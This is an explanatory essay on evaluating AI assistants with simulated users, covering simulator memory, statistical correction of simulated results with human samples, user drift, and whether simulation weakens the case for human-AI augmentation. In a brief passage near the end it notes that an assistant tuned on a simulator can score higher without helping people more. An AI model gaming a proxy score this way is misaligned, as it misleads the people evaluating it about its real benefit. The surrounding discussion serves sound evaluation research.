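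The human result is not strong evidence against these assistants either. Of the 76 people recruited, 12 did not finish, and the researchers excluded another 34 for rushing or leaving the first summary unchanged. This left only 8 to 13 people in each of the three groups. Still, the slower assistant may have worn people out, and a simulator that doesn't tire would not show this problem.

### Simulators with a memory

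Several research groups have built simulated users that last for more than one conversation. Most of them use the simulator to test whether the assistant remembers the user, so the user has little reason to change:

- *SIM-UT* (2026), which tests medical advice chatbots, separates a user's lasting traits from the situation in each conversation. Its equivalent of long-term memory is a fixed description, such as a parent in South Africa who is short of time.
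- *MemAudit* (2026) gives an invented user a bank of memories and tells it to show impatience or confusion where this fits.
- *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) runs users through ten sessions to see whether the assistant remembers preferences such as short answers.
- *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) simulates weeks or months of sessions in which preferences drift, for example when a user slowly loses interest in a film director.

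In the last of these, a program decides when the user's preferences change, so the assistant must track these changes but does not cause them. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) argues that simulated users should change in response to their experiences and to what the assistant does.

Research on recommendation systems comes closer to this. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), simulated users choose from recommended items, and a language model periodically reviews their history and updates their profile. Recommendations can therefore change a user's tastes, which then affect later recommendations. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) describes simulators in which satisfaction and fatigue influence whether the user continues. Such simulators often start from records of real users' choices, but these records do not show whether the users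 became more or less able to do something alone.

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) compared its simulators with people on ten memory tasks. The language models remembered far more than people, and telling them to imitate someone with a limited memory generally did not fix this. Forcing a model to summarise what it had read into four slots, about the number of things people can hold in mind at once, made its memory more humanlike. Simulators with more humanlike memory were also more useful for deciding how to present information to learners. These tests cover what people remember from a task but do not show how their skills change over months.

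A developer could combine this approach with the rule from the invented example. A program would store the user's skill as a number, update it after each session, and limit what the language model can do in the next one. The developer would then not have to rely on the model to pretend it had forgotten something. But the program would need a rate of learning or loss, measured in people, for each way of using the assistant. If the developer guessed these rates, any loss of skill in the simulation would only reflect the guess.

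## How can a few real participants correct many simulated ones?

A developer can run thousands of sessions with simulated users, test a random sample of cases with both simulated users and people, and use the differences to correct the simulated average. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the simulator is badly wrong. But a poor simulator hardly reduces the number of human sessions needed, and the correction can fail for an assistant that people have not yet tried.

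### Resembling people or correcting for the difference

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two ways of justifying conclusions from simulated participants. In heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated responses resemble human ones in some known cases, then treat the two as interchangeable in new cases. In statistical calibration, they collect some human data for the question at hand and use it to measure and remove the simulator's error.

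Heuristic validation can be enough for exploratory work, which looks for ideas worth testing, for example by choosing which of ten designs to try on people. Hullman and colleagues argue that confirmatory work, which tests a specific claim, such as that a new assistant raises users' success rate, needs calibration.

Even exploratory results can mislead. Hullman and colleagues cite a study that repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but they also gave significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant with people. If one model had both rates, a significant simulated result would be no evidence that people would show the effect.

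Even a highly accurate simulator can get a comparison between two assistants wrong if its errors favor one of them. Suppose it predicts the outcome correctly in 90 of 100 sessions with each assistant. If all ten errors with assistant A count failures as successes, and all ten with assistant B count successes as failures, the simulated difference between their success rates is off by 20 percentage points.

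As with Kang's persona panels, running more simulated sessions only makes a wrong answer look more certain. If the assistant succeeds with 75 per cent of simulated users but 60 per cent of people, 10,000 simulated sessions give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 74 to 76 per cent. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes limiting the number of simulated responses so that the interval accounts for the model's error as well as chance. For yes-or-no questions, this limit is roughly the number of real respondents who would be as informative as the model.

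### The correction step by step

The correction comes from a method that statisticians call prediction-powered inference. For an average such as a success rate, it is

estimate = λ × (simulator's average over many cases) + average of (human result − λ × simulated result) over the few cases with both

The number λ sets how much weight the simulator gets. Suppose simulated users succeed in 75 per cent of 5,000 cases. The developer draws 100 more cases in the same way and tests them with both people and simulated users. People succeed in 60 per cent of these and simulated users in 78 per cent. With λ = 1, the estimate is 75 + (60 − 78) = 57 per cent.

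The simulator's general overestimation cancels out, because it raises both the 75 and the 78. The difference between them suggests that the 100 cases were slightly easier than usual, so the correction lowers the human result of 60 by 3 points. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 37.5 + (60 − 39) = 58.5 per cent. With λ = 0, the simulator has no influence, and the estimate is the human average of 60.

For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average, since a random sample is as likely to be too easy as too hard. The choice of λ affects only how much the estimate varies by chance. With very many simulated cases, nearly all of that variation comes from the n cases with human results:

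variance = (σ_H² − 2λρσ_Hσ_S + λ²σ_S²) / n

Here σ_H and σ_S are the standard deviations of the human and simulated results, and ρ is the correlation between them. The variance is smallest when λ = ρσ_H/σ_S, which leaves

variance = (1 − ρ²) × σ_H² / n

The human-only average has a variance of σ_H²/n, so using the simulator reduces the variance by a fraction ρ². The same precision requires only (1 − ρ²) times as many human-tested cases. With a finite number N of simulated cases, the saving shrinks to ρ² × N/(n + N), as Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*.

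### How many human tests it saves

The correlations from ChatBench illustrate the possible savings. The table shows how many questions people would have to answer to match the precision of 100 human-tested questions without a simulator:

| Source of the prediction | ρ, GPT-4o | Questions needed | ρ, Llama 3.1 8B | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted simulator | 0.41 | 83 | 0.39 | 85 |
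| AI-alone score | 0.49 | 76 | 0.61 | 63 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 0.63 | 60 | 0.65 | 58 |

Chang and colleagues did not apply the correction, so this calculation is only an illustration. It assumes a very large supply of simulated questions and the best λ. Under those assumptions, using the AI-alone score would save more human tests than using the prompted simulator, and it would require no simulated user. The fine-tuned simulator would save the most, but its training used human conversations on 237 questions. At a saving of 40 per cent, it would make up for those 237 only after later tests that would otherwise have needed about 600 human-tested questions.

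The saving also depends on the unit over which researchers measure ρ. In ChatBench the unit is a question, and each question in the comparison had at least five human answers, so sixty questions could mean 300 or more answers. Averaging several people's answers removes some individual variation, so the correlation is usually higher for averages than for single sessions. In SimulatorArena, the rank correlation for single tutoring conversations was 0.36 even with the best user profile. If the ordinary correlation were similar, the simulator would save about 13 per cent of the human conversations.

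Savings in behavioural research have been about that size. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined estimate was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 per cent. In *Validating language models as study participants*, a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman explains that human behaviour is often too noisy for any model to predict well. That noise limits how much a better simulator would help.

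Comparing two assistants requires another correlation, the one between the human and automatic score differences. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the correction to the difference between two systems' scores on the same inputs, and the share of human judgments saved is the square of this correlation. A simulator may predict well which tasks are hard for everyone but not which tasks assistant A handles better than assistant B. If ρ is 0.63 for each assistant's scores but 0.2 for the differences, the correction saves about 40 per cent of human judgments when scoring one assistant but only 4 per cent when comparing the two. The correlation can also be higher for differences than for scores, so researchers have to measure it.

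ChatBench shows a similar drop for uplift, the team's improvement over people working alone. Across questions, the AI-alone score correlated at about 0.45 with the team's score but only 0.26 with uplift. The squared correlations are 0.20 and 0.07, so the AI-alone score would be moderately useful for estimating team scores but nearly useless for estimating uplift.

### When there are too few people

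*PPI++* (2023), which introduced λ, describes the corrected estimate as never worse than the human-only one. That holds for large samples, but with few human results, the estimate of λ is itself unreliable. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated when the correction does more harm than good. For normally distributed results and unlimited simulated cases, it helps only if

ρ > 1 / √(n − 2)

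With 100 human-tested cases, the correlation has to exceed 0.10 for the simulator to help, and with ten it has to exceed 0.35. A prompted simulator with a correlation of 0.41 would barely help in a pilot with ten cases.

Choosing λ and calculating the estimate from the same human results also tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. To avoid this, researchers can split the human cases in half, choose λ on each half, apply it to the other half and average the two estimates. With n human cases, this raises the required correlation to 1/√(n/2 − 2), which is 0.14 for 100 cases and 0.58 for ten.

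### Human samples that do not match the users

The correction assumes that the cases tested with people come from the same mix of users and tasks as the simulated ones. Suppose a simulator overstates success by 20 points for beginners and 5 points for experienced users. In a human sample with equal numbers of each, the average error is 12.5 points. If 80 per cent of the assistant's actual users are beginners, the right correction is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 points, so the estimate would be 4.5 points too high. Weighting the participants to match the real users would fix this, but only for characteristics that the researchers know and have recorded.

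The choice of tasks can cause the same problem. In *Lost in Simulation*, tests with simulated customers overestimated the assistant's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. A correction based on human data from only the moderate tasks would lower the assistant's score on the hardest tasks when it should raise it.

Using real participants only for the cases where several simulators disagree most can leave many errors uncorrected. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested this approach with six language models answering 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries. An estimate of the difference between two countries counted as invalid if it was clearly off by more than 10 percentage points. Sending the 20 per cent of comparisons with the most disagreement to people reduced the share of invalid estimates from 63.7 per cent to 54.8 per cent among the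 remaining comparisons, excluding those where the data were inconclusive.

More than half of the remaining conclusive estimates were therefore still wrong, even though the models agreed more on them. All six models shared 58 per cent of the variation in error across all the answers. Disagreement can help researchers decide where to use human sessions, but the human sample should still include cases where the simulators agree. Researchers also need to know each case's chance of selection and give more weight to cases that were less likely to be chosen.

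### Carrying a correction over to a new assistant

Reusing an old correction for a new assistant would save the most human tests, but it requires stronger assumptions. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), by Joel Persson and two colleagues at Spotify, sets out these assumptions for A/B tests, which randomly assign people to one of two versions of a product. Corrected simulations can replace the people only if the simulated result captures every way the change affects people and the relationship between simulated and human results stays the same.

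Suppose a new assistant sounds warmer than earlier ones, and this makes real people trust it more but doesn't change simulated users' trust. A correction learned from the earlier assistants would miss this difference, and no amount of data on those assistants would reveal it.

Persson and colleagues tried the approach on 417 headline tests from the website Upworthy, each comparing a headline phrased as a question with one that was not. Questions lowered the share of readers who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini predicted a drop of 0.045 points, or 39 per cent of the real effect. The two most flexible corrections, trained on real clicks from other tests in the archive, increased the estimated drop to between 0.072 and 0.079 points. The remaining gap was no longer statistically significant, and Persson and colleagues describe it as closed, but the corrected estimates recovered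 only about two-thirds of the effect. The training data already included question headlines, so this was not a test on a new treatment.

Zerhoudi offers some evidence that a correction can carry over. The study used each question's average error in seven countries to correct the models' answers in the other five, which reduced the error there from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Corrections taken from unrelated questions increased it to 24.6. The method worked best for questions on which the models made similar errors in every country. By analogy, a correction may carry over between two versions of an assistant if the simulator makes both look better than they are by the same amount, but results across countries in a survey are weak evidence about new assistants.

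### Treatments that change the simulated person

A new assistant can also cause user drift, the change in the simulated person that Lin and colleagues warn about. In their example, two health coaches talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. The language model plays a serious athlete for the coach who uses technical terms and someone less active for the coach who speaks more generally. If the less active man is more satisfied, he may just be easier to please.

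One test for drift used assistants that discussed a book or film either favourably or unfavourably. Simulated users' answers about fixed facts, such as whether they had already heard of the title, differed between the two versions, and the size of the difference varied widely between models. For films, the two smallest and oldest models showed very little difference, perhaps because they infer less about a person from the conversation.

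Adding details to the persona to remedy this confounding introduces another bias. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023), which described the confounding earlier, found that simulated people give too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. For example, a persona that specifies a user's income may make price matter more to the simulated user than it does to real people with that income.

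If people test both assistants, drift does not bias the corrected comparison, because the correction includes any error the drift causes. Drift still makes the simulator less useful, because it lowers the correlation between the simulated and human differences. If people test only assistant A, the correction cannot include error from drift that occurs only with assistant B.

### A design for comparing two assistants

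Suppose a firm wants to know whether its new assistant B helps customers more than its current assistant A. A case is one task with one type of customer, and the firm samples cases in proportion to how often each occurs among its real customers.

1. **Simulated screening.** The firm runs both assistants on 5,000 cases, with several conversations per case to average out the simulator's randomness. It fixes obvious faults in B and repeats the run. It also asks the simulated users about fixed facts to check for drift. This is the middle tier that Kulveit and colleagues propose for simulation, so a good result earns B a human test, not a release.
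2. **Random human subsample.** The firm stops changing both assistants and draws new cases at random. For each case, one person works with A and another with B, with chance deciding who gets which. Simulated users do the same cases.
3. **Corrected comparison.** The firm applies the correction to the difference between B and A, choosing λ by splitting the human cases in half.
4. **Transfer check.** The firm calculates the simulator's average error with A, uses it to predict B's success rate with people, and compares the prediction with the real result.

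The number of human-tested cases depends on the smallest difference that would matter to the firm. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of Δ, it needs about

n = (2.8 × σ_D / Δ)² × (1 − ρ_D²)

where σ_D is the standard deviation of the human differences and ρ_D is their correlation with the simulated ones. With σ_D = 65 points, Δ = 10 points and ρ_D = 0.4, this gives about 280 cases, compared with 330 without the simulator. Each case takes two people, so the simulator saves about 100 of 660 human sessions.

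Suppose the results are:

| | A | B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, 5,000 cases | 74% | 82% | +8 |
| Simulated users, 280 cases | 75% | 85% | +10 |
| People, same 280 cases | 60% | 72% | +12 |

With λ = 0.5, the corrected difference is 0.5 × 8 + (12 − 0.5 × 10) = 11 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. B is very probably better, although its lead could be anywhere from 4 to 18 points.

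The transfer check tests whether a correction measured with assistant A also works for assistant B. The simulator overstated A's success rate by 15 points on the 280 cases. Subtracting 15 points from B's simulated rate of 85 per cent predicts 70 per cent, close to the real 72. The check needs no extra participants, but its margin of error is about 8 points, so it could easily miss a moderate error. Simulators that researchers have checked with only one assistant, such as those of Kantharuban and Mueller, also need this check.

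Because the prediction was close, the firm could reasonably use the old correction to screen minor revisions of B. For a major redesign, it should recruit people again, because a correction is least dependable for assistants that differ most from those people have tried. If the prediction had been far off, the firm would need new human results for every assistant it wanted to compare.

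## If the human can be simulated, does the case for augmentation survive?

The case for augmentation, meaning AI that helps people do their work instead of replacing them, survives where people bring their own wishes, give their consent or gain something. It is much weaker where they contribute only skill at the task, because if a second AI system can supply that skill, a high team score is no longer a reason to keep the person.

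### The dilemma

Suppose an assistant working alone writes an acceptable summary of a contract 60 per cent of the time. With a paralegal who checks its drafts, the rate is 80 per cent, so the paralegal seems to add 20 points. To make the test cheaper, the developer replaces the paralegal with a simulated one. Either possible result causes trouble:

- If the simulated paralegal and the assistant also reach 80 per cent, two AI systems have earned the team's score with nobody present. The score then gives a law firm no reason to employ the paralegal.
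- If they reach a different figure, the test has measured how two AI systems work together, and its score is not about paralegals.

The 20 points come from comparing the team with the assistant alone. But the simulated paralegal and the assistant together are also an AI system without a person, one that happens to use more computing. A stricter measure would be

person's contribution = team score − best score of any AI-only system the firm could afford

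In the example, that is 80 − 80 = 0.

Parts of this argument have already been published. *Cyborg evals*, a forum post that proposes testing people together with the AI tools they use, notes that people are in trouble once a model alone can do everything the model and a person can do together. The post is about real people. The argument here adds that a successful simulator of people could help build such a model. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) links replacing research participants to a wider ambition in AI to replace human workers.

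Balog and Zhai argue in *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) that a perfect user simulator is probably as hard to build as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human abilities across a wide range of tasks. If so, anyone with a perfect simulator could also automate most of the simulated people's work. In their earlier book, *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), they expect assistants and simulators to converge, as assistants become more humanlike and simulators get better at the tasks themselves.

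A firm that wants to replace one paralegal needs much less than a perfect simulator. A program that checked contracts in a way no paralegal would, but still brought the score to 80 per cent, would threaten the job just as much. The dilemma conflates two properties of the AI partner: how capable it is, which the paralegal's job depends on, and how closely it resembles a paralegal, which the value of the test depends on.

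### The wind tunnel

A simulated score can provide information about people even if it doesn't match theirs exactly, so calling it "not about people" is too strong. Engineers learn a lot from testing a model aircraft in a wind tunnel, but they correct the measurements for known errors and fly the real aircraft before selling it. Kulveit and colleagues similarly reserve simulated users for early screening. Even if a simulated paralegal's score of 75 per cent with the assistant is too high or too low, simulated scores may still rank several assistants correctly, and researchers can use a sample of real paralegals to correct the scores.

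The comparison with a wind tunnel doesn't resolve the other half of the dilemma. A model aircraft can't carry passengers, however well it reproduces the airflow, so its success is no reason to cancel the real aircraft. But when work consists of reading and writing, a good enough imitation of it produces the same result. For example, a simulated paralegal can find a missing clause in a contract.

### Who would deploy a faithful copy?

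A faithful simulator also copies people's mistakes. A simulated patient who forgets to say that a headache began suddenly makes a test of medical chatbots more realistic, but would be of no other use to a hospital. Balog and Zhai describe the opposite fault, a "superuser" effect in which a language model knows more than most people and answers too perfectly. They consider this a defect in a simulated user, although it is a benefit in an assistant. The simulator that makes a test accurate may therefore differ from the system that could replace a human worker.

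A person whose contribution is skill could still be replaced, because a firm would not need to reproduce their mistakes. In ChatBench, GPT-4o answered more high-school mathematics questions correctly alone than with people. A perfect simulation of those people would have been useful for testing, but anyone who only wanted correct answers would have done better using GPT-4o alone.

People sometimes contribute by making mistakes. An author who wants to know whether a leaflet is clear needs a reader who might misunderstand it, not an expert who understands everything. If a simulated reader made the same mistakes as the public, a publisher might well use it in place of human readers.

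### Wishes and facts that the test's author supplied

The simulated user often succeeds because somebody has specified its goals. *HAS-Bench*, the benchmark of human participation in which GPT-4.1 usually plays the human, contains 397 tasks adapted from earlier benchmarks. Its designers decided what each simulated person knows and what the AI agent can learn only by asking. The main difficulty in 107 tasks is information the agent lacks, and in another 114 it is a hidden constraint, which together make up 56 per cent of the benchmark.

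The paper presents its main comparison as a measure of the value of human participation. With the simulated human as an equal partner, five AI agents' success rates were on average 8.4 percentage points higher than when they worked alone. The gains varied a lot. On the 30 research tasks, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 13.3 to 66.7 per cent, with another copy of GPT-4.1 simulating the human. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest agent, gained nothing overall.

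The figure of 8.4 points could serve as an example of the dilemma, since "human participation" was valuable in runs where no people took part. But the second model supplied information as well as skill. In one airline task, the customer wants the cheapest economy flights on the following day. The agent working alone never asks about the cabin and leaves the customer in business class. The agent with a partner asks and gets it right. The partner could answer because the benchmark had told it what the customer wanted.

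So a person did contribute to the score, when they wrote the task. Outside the benchmark, nobody has written down what the next customer wants, and the customer has to decide. Researchers could measure how much of the gain comes from that written information by running the agent alone with all the hidden facts in its instructions. If the agent did as well as the pair, the simulated partner contributed only information.

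*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI agents with both simulated and real users. GPT-4o played the simulated users, with hidden information that the researchers had prepared for each task. Real users, who worked with the agents through a website, preferred the results of the best collaborative agents to those of fully autonomous ones 86 per cent of the time for travel plans, 74 per cent for data analysis and 66 per cent for related-work sections of research papers. Newer autonomous agents would probably do better than these, which used models from 2024. But a traveller's wishes would still matter, because the traveller both supplies them and judges whether the plan fits.

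This reply justifies keeping people in some roles more than in others. Somebody has to say what they want, but that may take only a minute. The reply is a weak reason to keep a clerk who passes on the customer's wishes, or an employee whose special knowledge is in a database that the firm could connect to the assistant.

Consent is harder to replace. In 35 of the *HAS-Bench* tasks, the agent must get approval before taking certain actions. On average, having a simulated partner raised the share of these tasks completed without an unauthorised action by 26.9 points. Simulation is a reasonable way to test whether an agent asks for permission. But no real person has consented when a simulated customer says "yes", so a bank that let a second model approve its customers' transfers would have removed the safeguard.

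### Uplift needs someone to benefit

A tutor who helps a student with fractions already knows the answer to the exercise, so the benefit is that the student learns to do something new. A simulated student may help predict that benefit but cannot receive it. Showing that two AI systems can solve the exercise together is therefore no argument against teaching the student.

This is a good reply wherever the purpose is the person's improvement, as in education, therapy or advice about one's own health. But the evaluation then has to measure that improvement, because a team score that counts only correct answers would be the same if the student had learned nothing. The measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose for team evaluations therefore include what people learn, how much mental effort they spend, whether they rely on the AI appropriately, and whether they feel in control, as well as the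 quality and speed of the work.

For a firm that buys contract summaries, the reply is weaker. The paralegal may learn from the work and certainly needs the wages, but the quality of the summaries reflects neither. The team score is therefore not a reason to protect the job, though there may be other good reasons.

Team tests can also be worthwhile when nobody wants to keep a human on the team. Kulveit and colleagues point out that tests of whether an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon are, in effect, tests of a human-AI team. If two AI systems could make the weapon without the person, the result would be more alarming, and the test would be no less useful.

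### When skill is all the person brings

If the paralegal has no private information about the contract, gives no consent on anyone's behalf, and works for a firm that cares only about the summaries, none of the replies above gives the firm a reason to keep the paralegal. The firm already has every fact the test's author wrote down, can leave out human mistakes, and does not count the benefit to the paralegal. The wind-tunnel comparison fails because the simulator's corrections are as usable as the paralegal's. The firm still needs the paralegal only if AI systems cannot yet do that part of the work or would cost more.

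The coding benchmark *CentaurEval*, published at ICML in 2026, provides evidence from a case like this. Luo and colleagues drew their 45 programmers from computer science students and recent graduates who regularly used AI coding tools. Each attempted two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, for up to an hour per task. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, ran Copilot in the AI-alone test shown here:

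| Tasks | Programmers alone | AI alone | Programmers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36.7% | 1.3% | 43.3% |
| Medium | 13.3% | 0.7% | 26.7% |
| Hard | 6.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| All | 18.9% | 0.7% | 31.1% |

In 90 attempts per condition, people solved 17 tasks alone and 28 with AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at 12 to 28 per cent for people alone and 23 to 41 per cent for the teams, but the improvement was statistically significant in a test that compared the same participants with and without AI. The AI system solved 3 of 450 tasks. It solved 13 when a researcher fixed procedural failures without helping with the problem itself.

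The programmers mainly contributed skill, because everything they needed to know was in the task. Some of the strategy came from the AI, as 51 per cent of participants said they adopted a fundamentally different approach it suggested.

A simulated programmer could not have replaced the human one in this study. The tasks were deliberately ones that leading models nearly always failed, so a simulator built from one of those models would probably have failed too, and its score would have been weak evidence of how programmers perform. If a later model can simulate the programmer well enough to reach 31 per cent, then AI systems can do these tasks at that rate without a programmer. When a person contributes only skill, a model can simulate them well only once AI systems can reach the same score without them.

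Luo and colleagues accept that whether a task needs a person depends on the model. They tested the models available in Copilot in July 2025, and coding systems have improved greatly since. *Cyborg evals* describes a later experiment in which Anthropic had a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a C compiler largely without supervision. The 31 per cent is therefore evidence that people added something to the models of mid-2025, but not that they add as much today.

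The same post uses chess to show how such an advantage can end. By 2005, computers were better than the best human players. For the next two years or so, people using computers could still beat computers alone. Whether they had any advantage between 2010 and 2017 is disputed, and since then they have had none. The goal in chess is fixed and doesn't depend on a player's private wishes, so success depends on task skill to an unusual degree. Most jobs are more mixed, so chess is a better guide to what may happen to parts of a job than to the whole.

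### A good worker is not always a good adviser

*CentaurBench*, released in August 2026, tests whether the models that are best at doing a job are also best at helping with it. Wongchamcharoen and colleagues chose seven tasks from real kinds of work and ran each in two modes. In automation mode, the model under test does the job. In augmentation mode, it advises a weaker worker model, which is the same for every assistant. A panel of language models compares the results in pairs without knowing their source, using criteria written for each task. The researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times.

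The two rankings were only modestly correlated. On five of the seven tasks, the best model at doing the job was not the best at assisting with it. On three tasks, the worker did better with no advice than with advice from any of the assistants. Averaged over all the tasks, only one model's advice was better than no advice.

One possible reason is that a strong model gives advice that only a strong model can use. Human experts have a similar problem, called the curse of knowledge, in that they find it hard to imagine not knowing what they know. The paper cites a 1989 experiment on this. Advice may also distract a weak model or fill up its instructions. The overall results alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

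The results support one premise of the case for team tests, that a benchmark of solo work is a poor way to choose an assistant. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey that covers benchmarks for AI at work, lists separate automation and augmentation ranks for *CentaurBench*, so a buyer can use the rank that fits the job. But when several models are almost equally good, chance can easily put different ones first in the two modes. The judges, which are language models, may also prefer a style of writing that clients would not.

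The benchmark does not show whether the same assistants would help or harm people. A person can ignore bad advice, ask what it means or use only the good parts. People may also be worse than the worker model at following long instructions, or may stop reading them. The assistant that helps a weak model most could therefore be a poor choice for a junior employee. Researchers could test this by giving the same advice to human workers on the same seven tasks and comparing them with a group that gets no advice.

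The results also don't give a reason to keep people in the work. The simulated worker is a model, so the results show how useful one AI system's advice is to another. A firm that found its best adviser this way could use it to direct cheaper models instead of employing people.

### The Turing trap

Erik Brynjolfsson, who proposed centaur evaluations with Andreas Haupt, has an argument for augmentation that does not depend on people being irreplaceable. In a 2022 essay, he wrote that machines that imitate people tend to replace their labour, which reduces workers' bargaining power and concentrates wealth and power among those who control the machines. He called this danger the "Turing trap", after the test a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human. He thinks machines that extend what people can do make their labour more valuable, but that developers, managers and governments have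 too many incentives to choose imitation.

The dilemma is about whether a firm should keep a worker, taking the technology as given, while the Turing trap is about which technology to build. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab wants team tests to guide that choice. These tests can be worth having even for a job that AI could eventually do alone, if society would be better off with tools that assist people.

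Simulated users weaken this argument in a different way, because an assistant tuned on a simulator can score higher without helping people more. A convincing simulator is also an imitation of a person, so research to make team tests cheaper could produce some of the technology that the tests were supposed to steer developers away from. Brynjolfsson apparently sees no conflict between the two kinds of research. The bibliography site ML Anthology lists him as a co-author of both the centaur paper and *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, from the same conference in 2025. A researcher can consistently use models to study people and oppose using them to replace workers, but the same simulator may be suitable for both purposes.

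Team tests are rare, so we can only guess how much they would change what developers build. Even without them, use of AI has not moved only towards automation. Kulveit and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which an automatic classifier labelled 52 per cent of tasks as augmenting the user, up from 47 per cent in 2025.

### Who decides what counts as good

One objection would remain even if the simulator were perfectly accurate. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with language models, comprising 13 research papers or technical reports and three commercial products. Fourteen listed speed or scale as a benefit, and eight listed cost. Some also listed more diverse data or protecting participants from harm. Ten were in favour of substitution, five were mixed and one was critical.

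Agnew and colleagues argue that these proposals conflict with the reasons for involving people. Participants represent their own interests and gain some influence over the technology, and researchers come to understand them by dealing with them directly. Suppose a hospital tests an assistant that helps nurses plan their shifts. Simulated nurses may fill the roster as quickly as real ones and give the assistant similar ratings. But real nurses might object that the test rewards full rosters and ignores rest between night shifts. They could also refuse to use the system, which would affect their own working hours.

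This objection still applies when a person's only contribution to the task is skill, because a right to be heard does not depend on being better than a machine. However, it supports involving people in decisions about the system, not necessarily keeping them in the job. The nurses could help decide how an automatic scheduler should work even if they no longer planned shifts themselves.

Using real participants does not guarantee them a say, either. The people in ChatBench answered exam questions for a few dollars and had no say in what counted as a good chatbot, so replacing them with a simulator would have taken away very little influence. The loss is greater in studies where participants can criticise the task, the scoring or the purpose of the system. Agnew and colleagues leave room for AI that supports participation. A hospital could use simulated nurses to find obvious faults in the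 scheduler and spend part of the savings on asking real nurses how to score a roster.
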